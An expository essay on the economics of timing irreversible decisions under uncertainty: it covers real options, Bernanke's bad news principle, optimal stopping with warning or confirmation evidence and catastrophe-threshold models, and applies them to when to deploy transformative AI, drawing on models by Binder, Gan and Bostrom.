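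Kwon and Lippman (2010), in *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating*, studied a firm that is ignorant of a fixed fact. The firm runs a small pilot project whose underlying profit rate is either high or low and never changes. Their example is the steelmaker Nucor, which built a pilot plant for a new casting method in 1989 and began building more plants in 1992. Random noise in the profits hides the true rate, so the firm can only update *P*, its probability that the rate is high:

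d*P* = [(*h* − *ℓ*)/*σ*] × *P*(1 − *P*) d*B*.

The high and low profit rates are *h* and *ℓ*, d*B* is the random surprise in the latest profits, and *σ* is now the amount of noise. Because *σ* is in the denominator, the firm updates its belief more slowly when profits are noisier. The term *P*(1 − *P*) shrinks towards zero as the firm becomes sure of either rate.

The best policy is to expand if *P* rises to an upper threshold, abandon the project if *P* falls to a lower one, and keep the pilot going in between. More noise brings the two thresholds closer together, because better evidence would take too long to arrive and the firm should settle for less certainty. A larger *σ* therefore makes waiting less valuable, the opposite of its effect in McDonald and Siegel's model. It doesn't always make the wait shorter, since a firm with noisier evidence needs less of it but gathers it more slowly.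 Adding noise lengthens the expected wait when there is little noise to begin with, and can lengthen or shorten it when there is already a lot.

So it matters what is becoming more uncertain. If the two cases in the crossing example were further apart, with crossing worth 100 if safety is easy and 15 if it is hard, the average would still be 57.5, but waiting to learn would be worth 67.2 instead of 64.8. With the original values, but a test that is right 90% of the time in either case instead of perfect evidence, waiting is worth 61.2. With a test that is right 75% of the time, waiting is worth 55.8, and the decision-maker should cross now because they can expect to learn less.

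The word "learning" can hide these differences. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two countries racing to build human-level AI. In its "safety learning function", the chance of a well-behaved system rises with the time spent on safety research before deployment. This is safety progress in the sense used here, and neither country discovers that the problem was harder than it had thought.

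A firm's profits can also fluctuate around a growth rate it doesn't know. Gierens and Neumann (2025) study this case in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability*, where the growth rate is either low or high. The single threshold becomes a curve, because the more confident the firm is of high growth, the lower the profit at which it should invest. The *b*/(*b* − 1) formula gives the curve's two endpoints. With an interest rate of 8% and a volatility of 20%, a firm certain of zero growth should wait for a yearly profit of about 13.1% of the cost, and one certain of 4% growth should wait for about 11.1%. A firm unsure which rate is true has to keep revising its threshold as evidence comes in.

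Waiting does not always reduce ignorance of a fixed fact, as *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) shows. A project needs $1 of work, after which there is an even chance that it is finished and an even chance that it needs another $4. Once finished, it pays $2.80. The average cost of finishing is $3, so the project looks like a loss. But a firm that starts, and gives up if the extra $4 turns out to be necessary, makes 0.5 × 2.80 − 1 = $0.40 on average. The firm learns nothing by waiting, so it should start now, and the uncertainty makes starting worthwhile. The argument depends on being able to give up after the first dollar, so it could justify the early stages of work on a dangerous technology if people can still stop after them, but it cannot justify the irreversible transition itself.

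## The bad news principle: why only possible regret counts in favour of waiting

In the crossing example, waiting one period to learn whether safety is easy or hard is worth 7.3 more than crossing now. That figure averages a case where waiting helps and a case where it hurts.

| If safety is | Cross now | Wait and learn | Effect of waiting | Times ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard | 20 | 0.96 × 40 = 38.4 | +18.4 | +9.2 |
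| easy | 95 | 0.96 × 95 = 91.2 | −3.8 | −1.9 |

The whole gain from waiting comes from the hard case, where someone who had crossed immediately would regret it. In the easy case the decision-maker crosses either way, so waiting only exposes them to the background hazard before they cross.

### Bernanke's rule

Bernanke found the same pattern in business investment and made a rule of it. Delay makes a project more expensive, through lost output or the extra cost of building faster later. But news arrives during the delay, and some of it would make an investor wish they had not committed. The investor should commit if and only if

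cost of delay > probability that the news reveals a mistake × expected size of the mistake.

To derive the rule for a crossing, replace the background hazard with a flat charge *k* on anyone who waits. (In Bernanke's model only investors who eventually build pay the extra cost, which changes the sums but not the argument.) As before, *B* is the worth of crossing and *F* the worth of the fallback. Crossing now is worth E[*B*], and waiting is worth E[max(*B*, *F*)] − *k*. The larger of *B* and *F* is *B* plus any amount by which *F* exceeds it, so

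waiting − crossing now = E[max(*F* − *B*, 0)] − *k*.

Only the cases in which the fallback beats crossing contribute to the average on the right. The average equals the probability of such a case times the average shortfall in those cases. In the example, this is ½ × (40 − 20) = 10, so the decision-maker should wait if *k* is below 10 and cross if it is above.

The choice depends on whether *k* is below 10, and the value of crossing in the easy case does not affect it. If that value rises from 95 to 9,500, crossing now is worth 4,760 instead of 57.5, but the value of waiting rises by the same amount, because a decision-maker who waits also collects the 9,500. Bernanke concluded that a project barely worth doing may be worth doing at once, while an enormously valuable one may be worth putting off. The published version of the paper (1983) named this the *bad news principle*: given what a project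 earns today, willingness to invest now depends on how bad the bad news might be, not on how good the good news might be.

Bernanke counts investing as a "mistake" if later news makes the investor wish they were still uncommitted, even if they would probably build in the end. This is because, when there are many periods, an investor who has not committed can also wait again.

The probability of regret depends on how far one period's news can move the investor's beliefs. Bernanke represents the estimated chance of success as the share of white marbles in an urn. Each good result adds a white marble, and each bad result adds a black one. If three of four marbles are white, one bad result lowers the estimate from 75% to 60%, but if 75 of 100 are white, it lowers the estimate only to about 74%. An investor with four marbles therefore has more reason to wait for the next result than one with 100,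 even though both start with the same estimate.

### Negative spreads

Only some kinds of added uncertainty make waiting more attractive. To identify them, Bernanke looks at how much better or worse off an investor will be next period for having committed rather than waited. The investor would regret committing if the result were below zero. One distribution of results is a *negative spread* of another if the chance of a result at or below each negative level is at least as high, and is higher for at least one such level. The definition places no condition on results above zero. If an investor is indifferent between committing and waiting, a negative spread will lead them to wait, as long as the cost of delay stays the same.

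A negative spread can favour waiting even when it makes a project better on average. In the crossing example with a flat charge of 10, the decision-maker is indifferent between crossing now and waiting. If the easy case improves from 95 to 200 and the hard case worsens from 20 to 10, crossing now is worth 105, almost twice what it was, but waiting is worth 110, so the decision-maker should wait.

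Whether news is good or bad depends on what else the investor could have done. In Bernanke's example of the energy cartel, suppose energy-saving machinery earns 10 a year whatever happens. Energy-hungry machinery earns 6 a year while the cartel lasts and 14 if it collapses. The odds of collapse are even, the outcome will be settled permanently next year, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Building the energy-saving machinery now is worth 100, building the energy-hungry machinery now is worth 96, and waiting is worth 108.

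If the energy-hungry machine could earn 24 after a collapse, building it now would be worth 141 and waiting would be worth 153. Waiting would still beat building that machine by 12, as before. But it would beat building the energy-saving machine by 53 instead of 8, because the owner of an energy-saving machine would have much more to regret after a collapse. So a better outcome can strengthen the case for waiting if committing now would mean missing it.

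### The same result over many periods

In most later models profits fluctuate for ever, so it is less obvious that good news should drop out of the decision. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke’s “Bad News Principle”*, proved that it does. In the model, a firm can pay *I* to enter a business it can never leave, and each period the profit moves one step up or down. The firm compares entering now with waiting until the profit first reaches the next step up.

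Let *G* be the present value of the profits the project would earn in the meantime. Let *D* be today's value of a dollar that arrives when the profit reaches the next step, allowing for the chance that it never does. Let *V*ᵤ be the value of the project at that moment. Then

entering now: *G* + *D* × *V*ᵤ − *I*

waiting for the next step: *D* × (*V*ᵤ − *I*)

The term *D* × *V*ᵤ appears in both lines and cancels. The firm should enter now if

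*G* > (1 − *D*) × *I*.

The left side is the profits the firm would miss by waiting. The right side is what it would save by paying the entry cost later, or never. Profits above today's level affect neither side, because the firm would collect them from the same date under either plan.

Pindyck's widget factory illustrates the cancellation. The price is $100 today and will move permanently to $150 or $50. By waiting for the higher price, the firm misses this year's $100 profit and an even chance of the low-price profits, which is worth $250 today, so *G* is $350. *D* is 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. The condition then implies that the firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642, the same figure Pindyck found by comparing the full values of building now and waiting. The $150 price does not enter the calculation, so the limit would still be $642 if the higher price were $1,500.

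Maoz also shows that if entering now beats waiting for the next step up, it beats waiting for any higher step, so a firm need not consider longer waits. The firm should therefore enter once the project would be worth its cost even if profits could never rise above today's level.

The proof also explains *smooth pasting*, a condition that economists had long used without a clear economic interpretation. In continuous-time models such as McDonald and Siegel's, the option at the investment threshold must be worth exactly as much as investing, and a small rise in the project's value must increase both by the same amount. Economists call the second requirement smooth pasting because the two curves meet without a kink. In Maoz's model, entering now is right exactly when a step up in profit would increase the value of waiting more than the value of the project. This inequality is a rearrangement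 of *G* > (1 − *D*) × *I*, and it becomes smooth pasting as the steps shrink. Smooth pasting therefore marks the point where the profits missed by waiting equal the saving from paying later.

A government can therefore tax or cap very high profits without changing when firms invest, although doing so makes the investment worth less. In *Incentives to (Irreversible) Investments Under Different Regulatory Regimes*, Panteghini and Scarpa (2001) compared an ordinary price cap with one that tightens when profits pass a certain level, and found that firms would make the same investment choices under both. In *Testing the Options Model with Professional Traders*, List and Haigh ran an experiment with students and professional traders and found that both groups behaved broadly in line with the principle.

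Maoz's steps rule out sudden jumps, which matter when things can go wrong all at once. Boyarchenko and Levendorskǐi, in *Real Options and the Universal Bad News Principle*, allow for jumps and note that smooth pasting can fail when they occur. Their rule is to invest once the project would pay even if the profit at each future date were only the lowest level reached by then.

The principle reverses for someone considering whether to give up an opportunity permanently. Maoz points out that a firm deciding whether to leave a business forever should consider only the good news it might miss. In the crossing example, waiting to learn is worth 26.4 more than promising never to cross. All of that comes from the easy case, which contributes 0.96 × ½ × (95 − 40), so making the hard case worse would not change it.

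### When waiting puts the prize at risk

A background hazard differs from a flat charge because it threatens everything the decision-maker hopes to gain. With a hazard *h*,

waiting − crossing now = (1 − *h*) × E[max(*F* − *B*, 0)] − *h* × E[*B*].

In the example this is 9.6 − 2.3 = 7.3. Only regret contributes to the first term, so good news still never counts in favour of waiting. A better easy case counts against waiting, because it raises E[*B*] and therefore the expected loss to the hazard.

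Suppose that crossing in the easy case is worth 950 instead of 95, and nothing else changes. Waiting then loses 38 in that case, or 19 after weighting by ½, while the weighted gain from the hard case is still only 9.2. Crossing now is worth 485 and waiting is worth 475.2, so the decision-maker should cross now. Crossing now is better than waiting whenever crossing in the easy case is worth more than 460.

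Chetty (2004), in *Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment*, studied firms in a similar position, for which delay postpones all of a project's revenue. In Chetty's model, a firm that expects a profit should invest now if waiting to learn would raise that expected profit by less than the interest rate. In the crossing example, learning raises the average value from 57.5 to 67.5, or 17%, which is more than the roughly 4% needed to make up for the hazard. If the easy case is worth 950, learning raises the average from 485 to 495, or only 2%. The evidence prevents the same mistake in both cases, but in the second the mistake is small relative to the average value.

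Chetty also finds that confident firms do not wait. In the original example, a decision-maker should cross at once if they are more than about 83% sure that safety is easy. With 950 at stake, being 33% sure is enough.

Good news cancels for Maoz's firm because waiting does not endanger the higher profits. Someone who waits to cross may not survive to collect the prize. This matters only if crossing would end the hazard. If it would not, crossing now faces the same 4% loss and is worth 55.2. Waiting then wins by 9.6, and it still wins by 9.6 when the easy case is worth 950. (This leaves out any benefit of having the new technology a period sooner.)

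A long construction time can also weaken the principle, because a firm that waits for good news must still build before it can profit. In *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, Maoz (2008) found that when construction takes long enough, more uncertainty can encourage investment over some range.

The advice to cross for 950 accepts a 42.5% chance of catastrophe, which some readers will find absurd. The arithmetic is correct, but the values behind it are extreme. If an easy case is worth 950 at a 5% risk of catastrophe, a safe crossing is worth 1,000. The fallback is worth only 40, and catastrophe 0. Anyone with those values would be indifferent between the certain fallback and a gamble with a 4% chance of a safe crossing and a 96% chance of catastrophe. Someone who would refuse that gamble should value the fallback more highly, and raising its value from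 40 to just over 60 is enough to make waiting the better choice again.

The fallback may also grow with the prize, since working on safety and crossing later is another chance at the same prize. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1,000 in both cases and the fallback is worth 400. Crossing is then worth 950 if safety is easy and 200 if it is hard. Every value is ten times the original, so waiting is better by 73 instead of 7.3, and the size of the prize has no effect on the choice. Anyone who argues for haste because the prize is enormous has to explain why people who received bad news could not still get the prize later.

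### "Catastrophe is the worst news there is, so delay"

The bad news principle seems to offer a quick argument for delay whenever a crossing could be catastrophic: only bad news counts in favour of waiting, and no news could be worse than extinction. But catastrophe is an outcome of crossing, and by the time it happens it is too late to be useful news. The bad news in the principle is a warning that arrives while there is still a choice. With that corrected, the argument needs four premises:

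1. Nobody can undo the crossing.
2. Waiting will reveal whether crossing is a mistake before anyone crosses.
3. If crossing is a mistake, the decision-maker has something better to do.
4. Avoiding the mistake is worth more than the wait costs.

Changing the example one feature at a time tests them.

| Version of the example | Cross now | Wait | Premise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5 | 64.8 | all four hold |
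| Crossing can be undone | 67.5 | 64.8 | nobody can undo it |
| Nothing is learned | 57.5 | 55.2 | waiting reveals the mistake |
| Fallback worth 15 | 57.5 | 55.2 | there is something better to do |
| Easy case worth 950 | 485 | 475.2 | the wait costs less than the mistake |
| All values ten times larger | 575 | 648 | all four hold |

Investment research supports treating the first two as real conditions. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, found that firms are more willing to invest now if they can sell capacity later. Drazen and Sakellaris (1999), in *News About News*, showed that firms invest less today when they hear that information may arrive sooner, even though the information could be good or bad. Crouzet and Eberly point out that the usual case for waiting assumes that information arrives even if the firm does not invest. They find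 that spending on research, unlike spending on equipment and buildings, has held steady or risen relative to GDP in most recessions since the Second World War.

The severity of the catastrophe matters mainly to the fourth premise, and it can favour either waiting or crossing sooner, because the background hazard could also cause a catastrophe. In the original example, waiting and then crossing only if safety is easy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 42.5% to about 6.4%, plus whatever danger comes with the fallback. If the fallback is reasonably safe, the case for waiting is stronger the worse a catastrophe would be. But for someone who will cross whatever they learn, waiting raises the chance of catastrophe from 42.5% to 44.8%, so a worse catastrophe is a reason to cross sooner.

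## How long to wait for evidence while a background hazard runs

In the crossing example, all the evidence arrives together, one period from now. Evidence about a dangerous technology is more likely to arrive irregularly over years, so a decision-maker who has received none after one year must decide whether to wait another. A *stopping rule* specifies in advance, for each state of the evidence, whether to cross or keep waiting.

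### Waiting for a warning

In the simplest case, the evidence is a warning incident, such as a safeguard failing in a trial, which will happen eventually if safety is hard and never if it is easy. A single warning therefore proves that safety is hard. Let *L* be the rate at which warnings arrive in the hard case. With *L* = 0.3 a year, the first warning takes a little over three years on average.

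Let *p* be the decision-maker's probability that safety is hard. A warning raises *p* to 1, and they take the fallback. Every quiet year lowers *p*. To see by how much, imagine 100 decision-makers, 50 of whom face the hard case. After a year, about 13 of those 50 have had a warning. That leaves 87 who have heard nothing, and 37 of them face the hard case, so each of the 87 should now put *p* at about 43%. In general, after *t* years of silence,

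*p*ₜ = *p*₀ exp(−*Lt*) / [*p*₀ exp(−*Lt*) + 1 − *p*₀].

Surviving the background hazard does not change *p*, because that hazard is the same in both cases.

Now let *S* be the worth of crossing if safety is easy, *D* its worth if safety is hard, *W* the worth of the fallback and *d* the background hazard. What does one more moment of waiting bring? A warning arrives at the rate *Lp*, and the decision-maker then gets *W* instead of the *D* they would have had by crossing. Meanwhile the hazard threatens, at the rate *d*, a crossing that is worth *pD* + (1 − *p*)*S* on average. They should therefore wait as long as

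*Lp*(*W* − *D*) > *d*[*pD* + (1 − *p*)*S*],

and cross once *p* has fallen to

*p*\* = *dS* / [*L*(*W* − *D*) + *d*(*S* − *D*)].

With the values of the crossing example (*S* = 95, *D* = 20, *W* = 40), even odds at the start and *L* = 0.3, the rule gives these results:

| Background hazard | Cross when *p* falls to | Silence needed | Transition risk on crossing | Worth of following the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
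| 4% a year | 0.42 | about 1 year | 37% | 57.8 |
| 1% a year | 0.14 | about 6 years | 16% | 62.6 |

Crossing at once is worth 57.5 in both rows. (The fallback stays at 40 in both. In reality a lower hazard would probably make life without the crossing better too, which would lengthen the wait further.)

At a hazard of 4%, the option to wait for warnings adds only 0.3 to the value of crossing at once, whereas certain knowledge after one period added 7.3. The gain is smaller because a year of watching has only about a 13% chance of producing a warning. Waiting is not justified if warnings in the hard case come less often than 0.23 times a year. At a hazard of 1%, this threshold falls to about 0.06 times a year, or one warning every 17 years.

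More frequent warnings always lower the threshold, but they do not always lengthen the wait, because a period without warnings is then stronger evidence of safety. At a hazard of 4%, the wait is about 1 year with 0.3 warnings a year, rises to 1.8 years with 0.6, and falls to 0.9 years with 3. The firm with a pilot plant in Kwon and Lippman's paper faces the same trade-off.

The absence of warnings is evidence only if somebody would have noticed a warning and passed it on. Suppose half of all warnings go unreported and the decision-maker doesn't know it. They wait a year and then make the transition believing that *p* is 42%, when it should be 46%. Had they known, they would not have waited, because warnings reach them at a rate of only 0.15 a year, below the minimum of 0.23 that justifies waiting.

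The rule also assumes that crossing initially looks better than the fallback. Someone who is more than 73% sure that safety is hard would prefer the fallback, worth 40, to crossing immediately. They must choose between taking the fallback now and waiting to see whether a long silence changes their mind.

### Why looking one step ahead is enough

The rule compares crossing now with waiting one more moment. This looks short-sighted, because a longer wait, such as ten years, might be worthwhile even when a shorter one is not.

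In this model, as silence lowers *p*, the gain from waiting another moment shrinks because a warning is less likely, and the expected loss grows because the crossing at stake is worth more. So once waiting stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. Probability theorists call this the *monotone case*. Ano (2026) sets out the theorem for it in *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems*, building on work by Chow and Robbins in the 1960s. Suppose that once stopping is at least as good as going exactly one step further, it remains so at every later step. Then it is best to stop the first time this is true.

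*A General Method for Finding the Optimal Threshold in Discrete Time* (2017) counts such problems among the few stopping problems that are easy to solve. Small changes to the warning model are enough to take the problem out of this class.

One such change is to have all the evidence arrive at once, from a decisive test that reports in three years. Another month of waiting brings no information, so a decision-maker who looks only one month ahead crosses today, which is worth 57.5. But waiting three years at a hazard of 4% a year is worth exp(−0.12) × 67.5, or 59.9. Waiting is better here if the result is no more than about four years away.

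False alarms make it harder to calculate when to give up. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, study people trying out a new machine that breaks down at either a high or a low rate. In their example, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after several incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787. If a good machine never breaks down, one breakdown proves the machine is bad, and Keller and Rady can derive the exact belief at which to give up. If good machines also fail now and then, users may still be hopeful enough after a breakdown to carry on. The value of continuing then depends on what they would do after each later breakdown, and no simple formula gives the cut-off.

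The same would happen to a decision-maker who could not be sure that a warning was genuine. They might respond to an alarm by waiting some years instead of taking the fallback, and a one-step-ahead rule would leave out the value of that delay. Ano finds something similar in a problem about picking out the last successes in a series of trials. If the success rate is unknown, each result changes the estimate, and in general the best rule has to be found by working backwards from the final trial.

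People learn by using the machine in Keller and Rady's model, but by waiting in the warning model. Keller and Rady also describe a model by Décamps and Mariotti that is closer to a crossing. In it, two firms consider an irreversible investment while a public signal may bring conclusive bad news. Once a firm invests, the signal is no longer useful to it.

### Waiting for confirmation

Evidence can also come as confirmation. Suppose that if safety is easy, somebody will eventually demonstrate it, at a rate of 0.3 a year, and that if it is hard, nobody ever will. In this case, the longer nobody demonstrates it, the more likely it is that safety is hard. After three years without a demonstration, a decision-maker who started at even odds should be 71% sure that safety is hard.

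This changes the value of waiting as well as the direction in which *p* moves. Waiting for confirmation is useful only to someone who is prepared *not* to cross without it, because anyone else would cross either way. So the decision-maker can sensibly either cross now or wait, crossing if confirmation comes and taking the fallback if the silence goes on too long. Looking only one step ahead would always favour crossing now, because one step of silence is never enough to change their mind.

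Under the second plan, they should give up once *L*(1 − *p*)(*S* − *W*), the rate at which they can expect to gain from a demonstration, falls below *dW*, the rate at which the hazard threatens the fallback. At a background hazard of 1%, that takes about 12 years, and the plan is worth 63.1, well above the 57.5 for crossing at once. At 4% they would give up after about 7 years, and the plan is worth only 55.0, so they should cross now. The two plans are equally good at a hazard of about 2.9%. (All this assumes that the fallback is still worth 40 whenever they take it up.)

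The same quiet decade can thus lead one decision-maker to cross and another to give up, since often nothing has yet gone wrong with a technology and nobody has yet shown that it is safe. If warnings in the hard case and confirmations in the easy case arrive equally often, silence carries no information and *p* does not change. If each arrives at a rate of 0.3 a year and the hazard is 4%, the decision-maker should wait for news however long it takes, because even ten quiet years would leave them as unsure as they were at the start. This plan is worth 59.6.

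### When only the catastrophe is visible

Most economic work on learning about catastrophes concerns a different situation, in which people gradually approach a threshold, as when they draw down a lake or add carbon dioxide to the air. The system collapses if they cross the threshold, and nobody knows where it is.

Tsur and Zemel, in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, analyse the case in which the collapse follows at once. Suppose the fish in a lake die if the water drops below some threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 metres. If the lake has come down from 100 metres to 80 without harm, the threshold must be below 80, so taking out the next metre has a 1 in 80 chance of killing the fish. At 40 metres, the chance is 1 in 40. If a metre of water is worth 5 and the fish are worth 300, the owner should stop drawing down the lake at 60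 metres. At that level, taking out the next metre has a 1 in 60 chance of killing the fish, an expected loss of 5, which equals the value of the water. For every metre after that, the expected loss would be greater than the water's value.

An owner who inherits the lake at 50 metres should leave it there. Lowering it further is too risky, and refilling it to 60 would give up water to avoid a danger that past experience has already ruled out. Tsur and Zemel find a range of levels at which it is best to stay put, from the level at which the risk becomes too great down to the level the owner would choose if there were no threshold.

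This owner learns nothing by waiting, because keeping the lake at 60 is safe but doesn't show whether 59 would be safe too. Waiting therefore lacks the value that Arrow and Fisher described, even though the uncertainty is large and the loss would be permanent.

Tsur and Zemel contrast this with collapses caused by outside events, such as a disease or a freak season. No water level is then entirely safe, and fish that survive one year at 60 metres may not survive the next. If the danger is the same at every level, the value of the fish, however large, doesn't affect the owner's choice of level, because that choice doesn't change the fish's chances of survival. The background hazard in the crossing problem is of this kind, except that a successful crossing may end it.

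In Narain and Fisher's model (*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, 1999), waiting reveals only whether a climate catastrophe happens. Because nobody can do anything useful after the catastrophe, the prospect of learning this gives no reason to delay a decision.

Learning where a threshold lies can still affect policy. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) includes this learning in a numerical model of the economy and the climate, in which a policymaker observes the climate's response in each period and revises their view of where the tipping point is. The possibility of tipping lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. In an earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), it raises the optimal near-term carbon tax by up to 45%. These effects are large, but they combine the risk of tipping with the learning, so they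 do not measure the value of learning alone.

The assumption that collapse follows at once fits many real dangers poorly. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare the problem to skating on thin ice, where the first crack comes some time before the ice gives way. In their model the skater cannot see the crack, so a planner might already have triggered a catastrophe without knowing it. They call the probability of this the *legacy of the past*.

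If the planner goes no further, the legacy falls with each quiet year by the same formula as *p* in the warning model, except that *L* is now the rate at which an already triggered catastrophe occurs. With an average delay of five years, a legacy of 50% falls to 12% after ten quiet years. A rapid recent rise in emissions therefore leaves a larger legacy than the same rise long ago, because its effects have had less time to appear.

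Liski and Salanié find that the best policy for a planner with a large legacy depends on how much the planner can still do to reduce the damage from a catastrophe. They compare the level the planner would aim for if a catastrophe were certainly coming with the level at which the planner would stop if it certainly were not. In a simulated epidemic, where the catastrophe is a breakdown of the health system, a planner who mainly values the economy would let infections reach 110 in the first case and only 50 in the second. Holding infections down would do little to limit the damage, so this planner prefers to keep the benefits of normal life until the breakdown, and accepts more infections the more likely it is that the breakdown is already coming. A planner who mainly wants to prevent deaths starts with a full lockdown instead. As months pass without a breakdown, this planner worries less that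 earlier infections may have triggered one, and eventually lets infections return to their starting level.

Part of the background hazard in the crossing problem may also be a legacy of things people have already done. If so, a 4% hazard will shrink as quiet years go by, and waiting will become less dangerous. A fall from 4% to 1% would lower the threshold for crossing from 0.42 to 0.14. A decision-maker who used today's hazard in the rule could then cross too early, because the warning model requires the expected loss from waiting to rise steadily, and here it would not.

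Tankov (2025) adds noise, so people cannot tell for certain whether the climate has already tipped. The best policy then alternates between strict and lax periods as the perceived danger rises and falls. A government can tighten and relax its climate policy many times, whereas someone deciding about a crossing can change their mind as often as they like only until they cross.

In all of these threshold models, the information comes from going further. Other models also allow learning by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), learning by waiting delays a technology's benefits, while learning by doing is risky because the technology's use is irreversible.

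### Two ways for safety to be hard

So far, "safety is hard" has meant that the transition risk is high and nobody is reducing it. In Binder's model, engineers reduce this risk over time, and it is best to cross when it has fallen to *d*/(*d* + *s*), where *s* is the yearly rate of safety progress. A decision-maker could then discover that safety is harder than expected because today's risk is higher than they thought or because it is falling more slowly.

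With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the two discoveries have very different effects:

| Transition risk today | Safety progress | Cross when the risk is | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% a year | 1% | 16 years |
| 20% | 10% a year | 1% | 30 years |
| 50% | 10% a year | 1% | 39 years |
| 20% | 1% a year | 9% | 79 years |
| 20% | 0.4% a year or less | 20% or higher | none |

A higher risk always means a longer wait. At a progress rate *s* of 10%, each doubling of the risk adds about seven years, the time engineers need to halve it. Slower progress also lengthens the wait at first, to a maximum of about 80 years. But the acceptable risk rises as progress slows, and by *s* = 0.4% it has reached the 20% the decision-maker faces today, so there is no longer any reason to wait. Even the 79-year wait only raises the chance of success from 80% to 84%.

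In the last row, the best choice is to cross at once despite a one in five chance of catastrophe, because Binder assumes that never crossing eventually ends in catastrophe. But if a safe crossing is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0, crossing at a 20% risk is worth 80, so someone with a fallback worth 85 should never cross. Learning that *s* is close to zero therefore favours crossing at once or never, depending on the fallback. It removes the case for waiting until the technology is safer, which is often what people mean when they say a problem is too hard to rush.

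Waiting to find out *s* can add very little risk. Suppose the risk of crossing is 20% and the decision-maker thinks *s* is equally likely to be 10% or zero. Crossing today succeeds 80% of the time. If they can never find out which is true, their best plan is to wait 24 years, which succeeds 87.0% of the time. If five years of work would settle it, they succeed 87.8% of the time. Those five years add almost no risk because if *s* is 10% they would have waited anyway, and if it is zero the background hazard lowers their chance of success by only 0.4 percentage points. But it is hard to tell a permanent standstill from a temporary one, and five years may well not be enough.

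A single discovery can be bad news about both the transition risk and *s*. Suppose a laboratory finds a serious flaw, and its estimate of the transition risk jumps from 20% to 50%. If engineers know how to repair such flaws, the higher risk is a reason to wait nine years longer. If nobody knows where to begin, the flaw is also evidence that *s* is low, and waiting may not be worthwhile.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around this uncertainty. It follows AI laboratories through the 18 months that, on one forecast, separate an AI that can fully automate software engineering from one that outdoes top experts at almost everything. Gan takes the figures from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. Safety research lowers the danger of every later system, and Gan values a month's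 pause as

(protection gained in the month × danger still ahead) − danger run during the month.

The first part, which Gan calls the benefit of learning, is safety progress in the sense used here. The danger during the pause comes from the AI that already exists, so it is small at the start and large near the end. At the start, a month of research removes about 8% of all later danger, and a year's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. After about the sixteenth month, a pause at the usual level of safety research adds more danger than it removes.

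If safety research achieves nothing, the first part of the formula is zero and a pause only adds exposure. In Gan's scenario, a rule that slows development by limiting computing power for research then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The exception is a pause during which computing power keeps growing, because the laboratory moves faster afterwards and spends less time with the most dangerous systems. An early year-long pause of this kind lowers the chance by 4.7 points, although that would reverse if faster progress were itself dangerous enough.

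At the start of Gan's scenario, a month's danger is so small compared with the danger ahead that a short pause would be justified even if research were about fifty times less productive. The decision-maker can therefore begin waiting without knowing much about *s*, but needs to know it to decide how long to continue or to promise anyone a result.

Gan quantifies the value of that knowledge for a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk and also guarantee that no stage of development arrives more than a year late. If research might be less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can guarantee both. If the regulator can rule out productivity below 0.69 times the assumed level, both guarantees are possible, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator can rule out anything below the assumed level, the loss falls to 4.1%.

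## A launch policy guided by safety tests: Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch a superintelligent system if engineers are making it safer and tests give some idea of how safe it is. He counts only the interests of people now alive.

This makes waiting much more harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. The background hazard in his model is therefore each person's chance of dying, 2.5% a year, which is 25 times the hazard in Binder's example.

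One version of the model has no tests and discounts future years of life by 3% a year. In that version, it is best to launch once the transition risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *s*).

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, *ρ* is the discount rate and *s* is the rate of safety progress. When *ρ* and *m*₁ are zero, the formula reduces to Binder's *d*/(*d* + *s*). If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the acceptable risk is about 15%, compared with about 1% in Binder's example.

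The best launch date depends heavily on the choice of viewpoint. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated a simpler case without discounting, in which the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. In this case, the best date for people now alive is about 8 months away. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Replying to another critic, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that his viewpoint is correct, but that it may form part of a more plausible view.

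### How the tests work

Testing starts when a system capable of superintelligence exists but nobody has launched it. The decision-maker knows how fast the transition risk will fall but not its initial level, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. In the first of Bostrom's eight scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. Progress is fastest at the start because researchers can now work on the real system. After 6.3 years, the risk is about 40% of its initial level.

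A new test takes place each time the risk falls by another 20%. In the first scenario, the tests take place about 2 months, 7 months, 20 months and 6 years from the start. Someone still waiting after the 20-month test therefore has to wait more than four years for the next result.

A system with a risk *r* of causing a catastrophe fails a test with probability *r*, so a system with a 20% risk passes four tests in five on average.

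Bostrom looks for the policy that does best on average across all the results the tests might give. He finds it by working backwards from a distant final date in steps of about 18 days. At each step, for each set of beliefs about the seven risks, he compares the value of launching with the value of waiting, including any test due before the next step. Decision theorists call this kind of problem a *partially observed Markov decision process*, because the decision-maker sees the test results but never the risk itself. Looking only one step ahead would not work, since most steps bring no test result.

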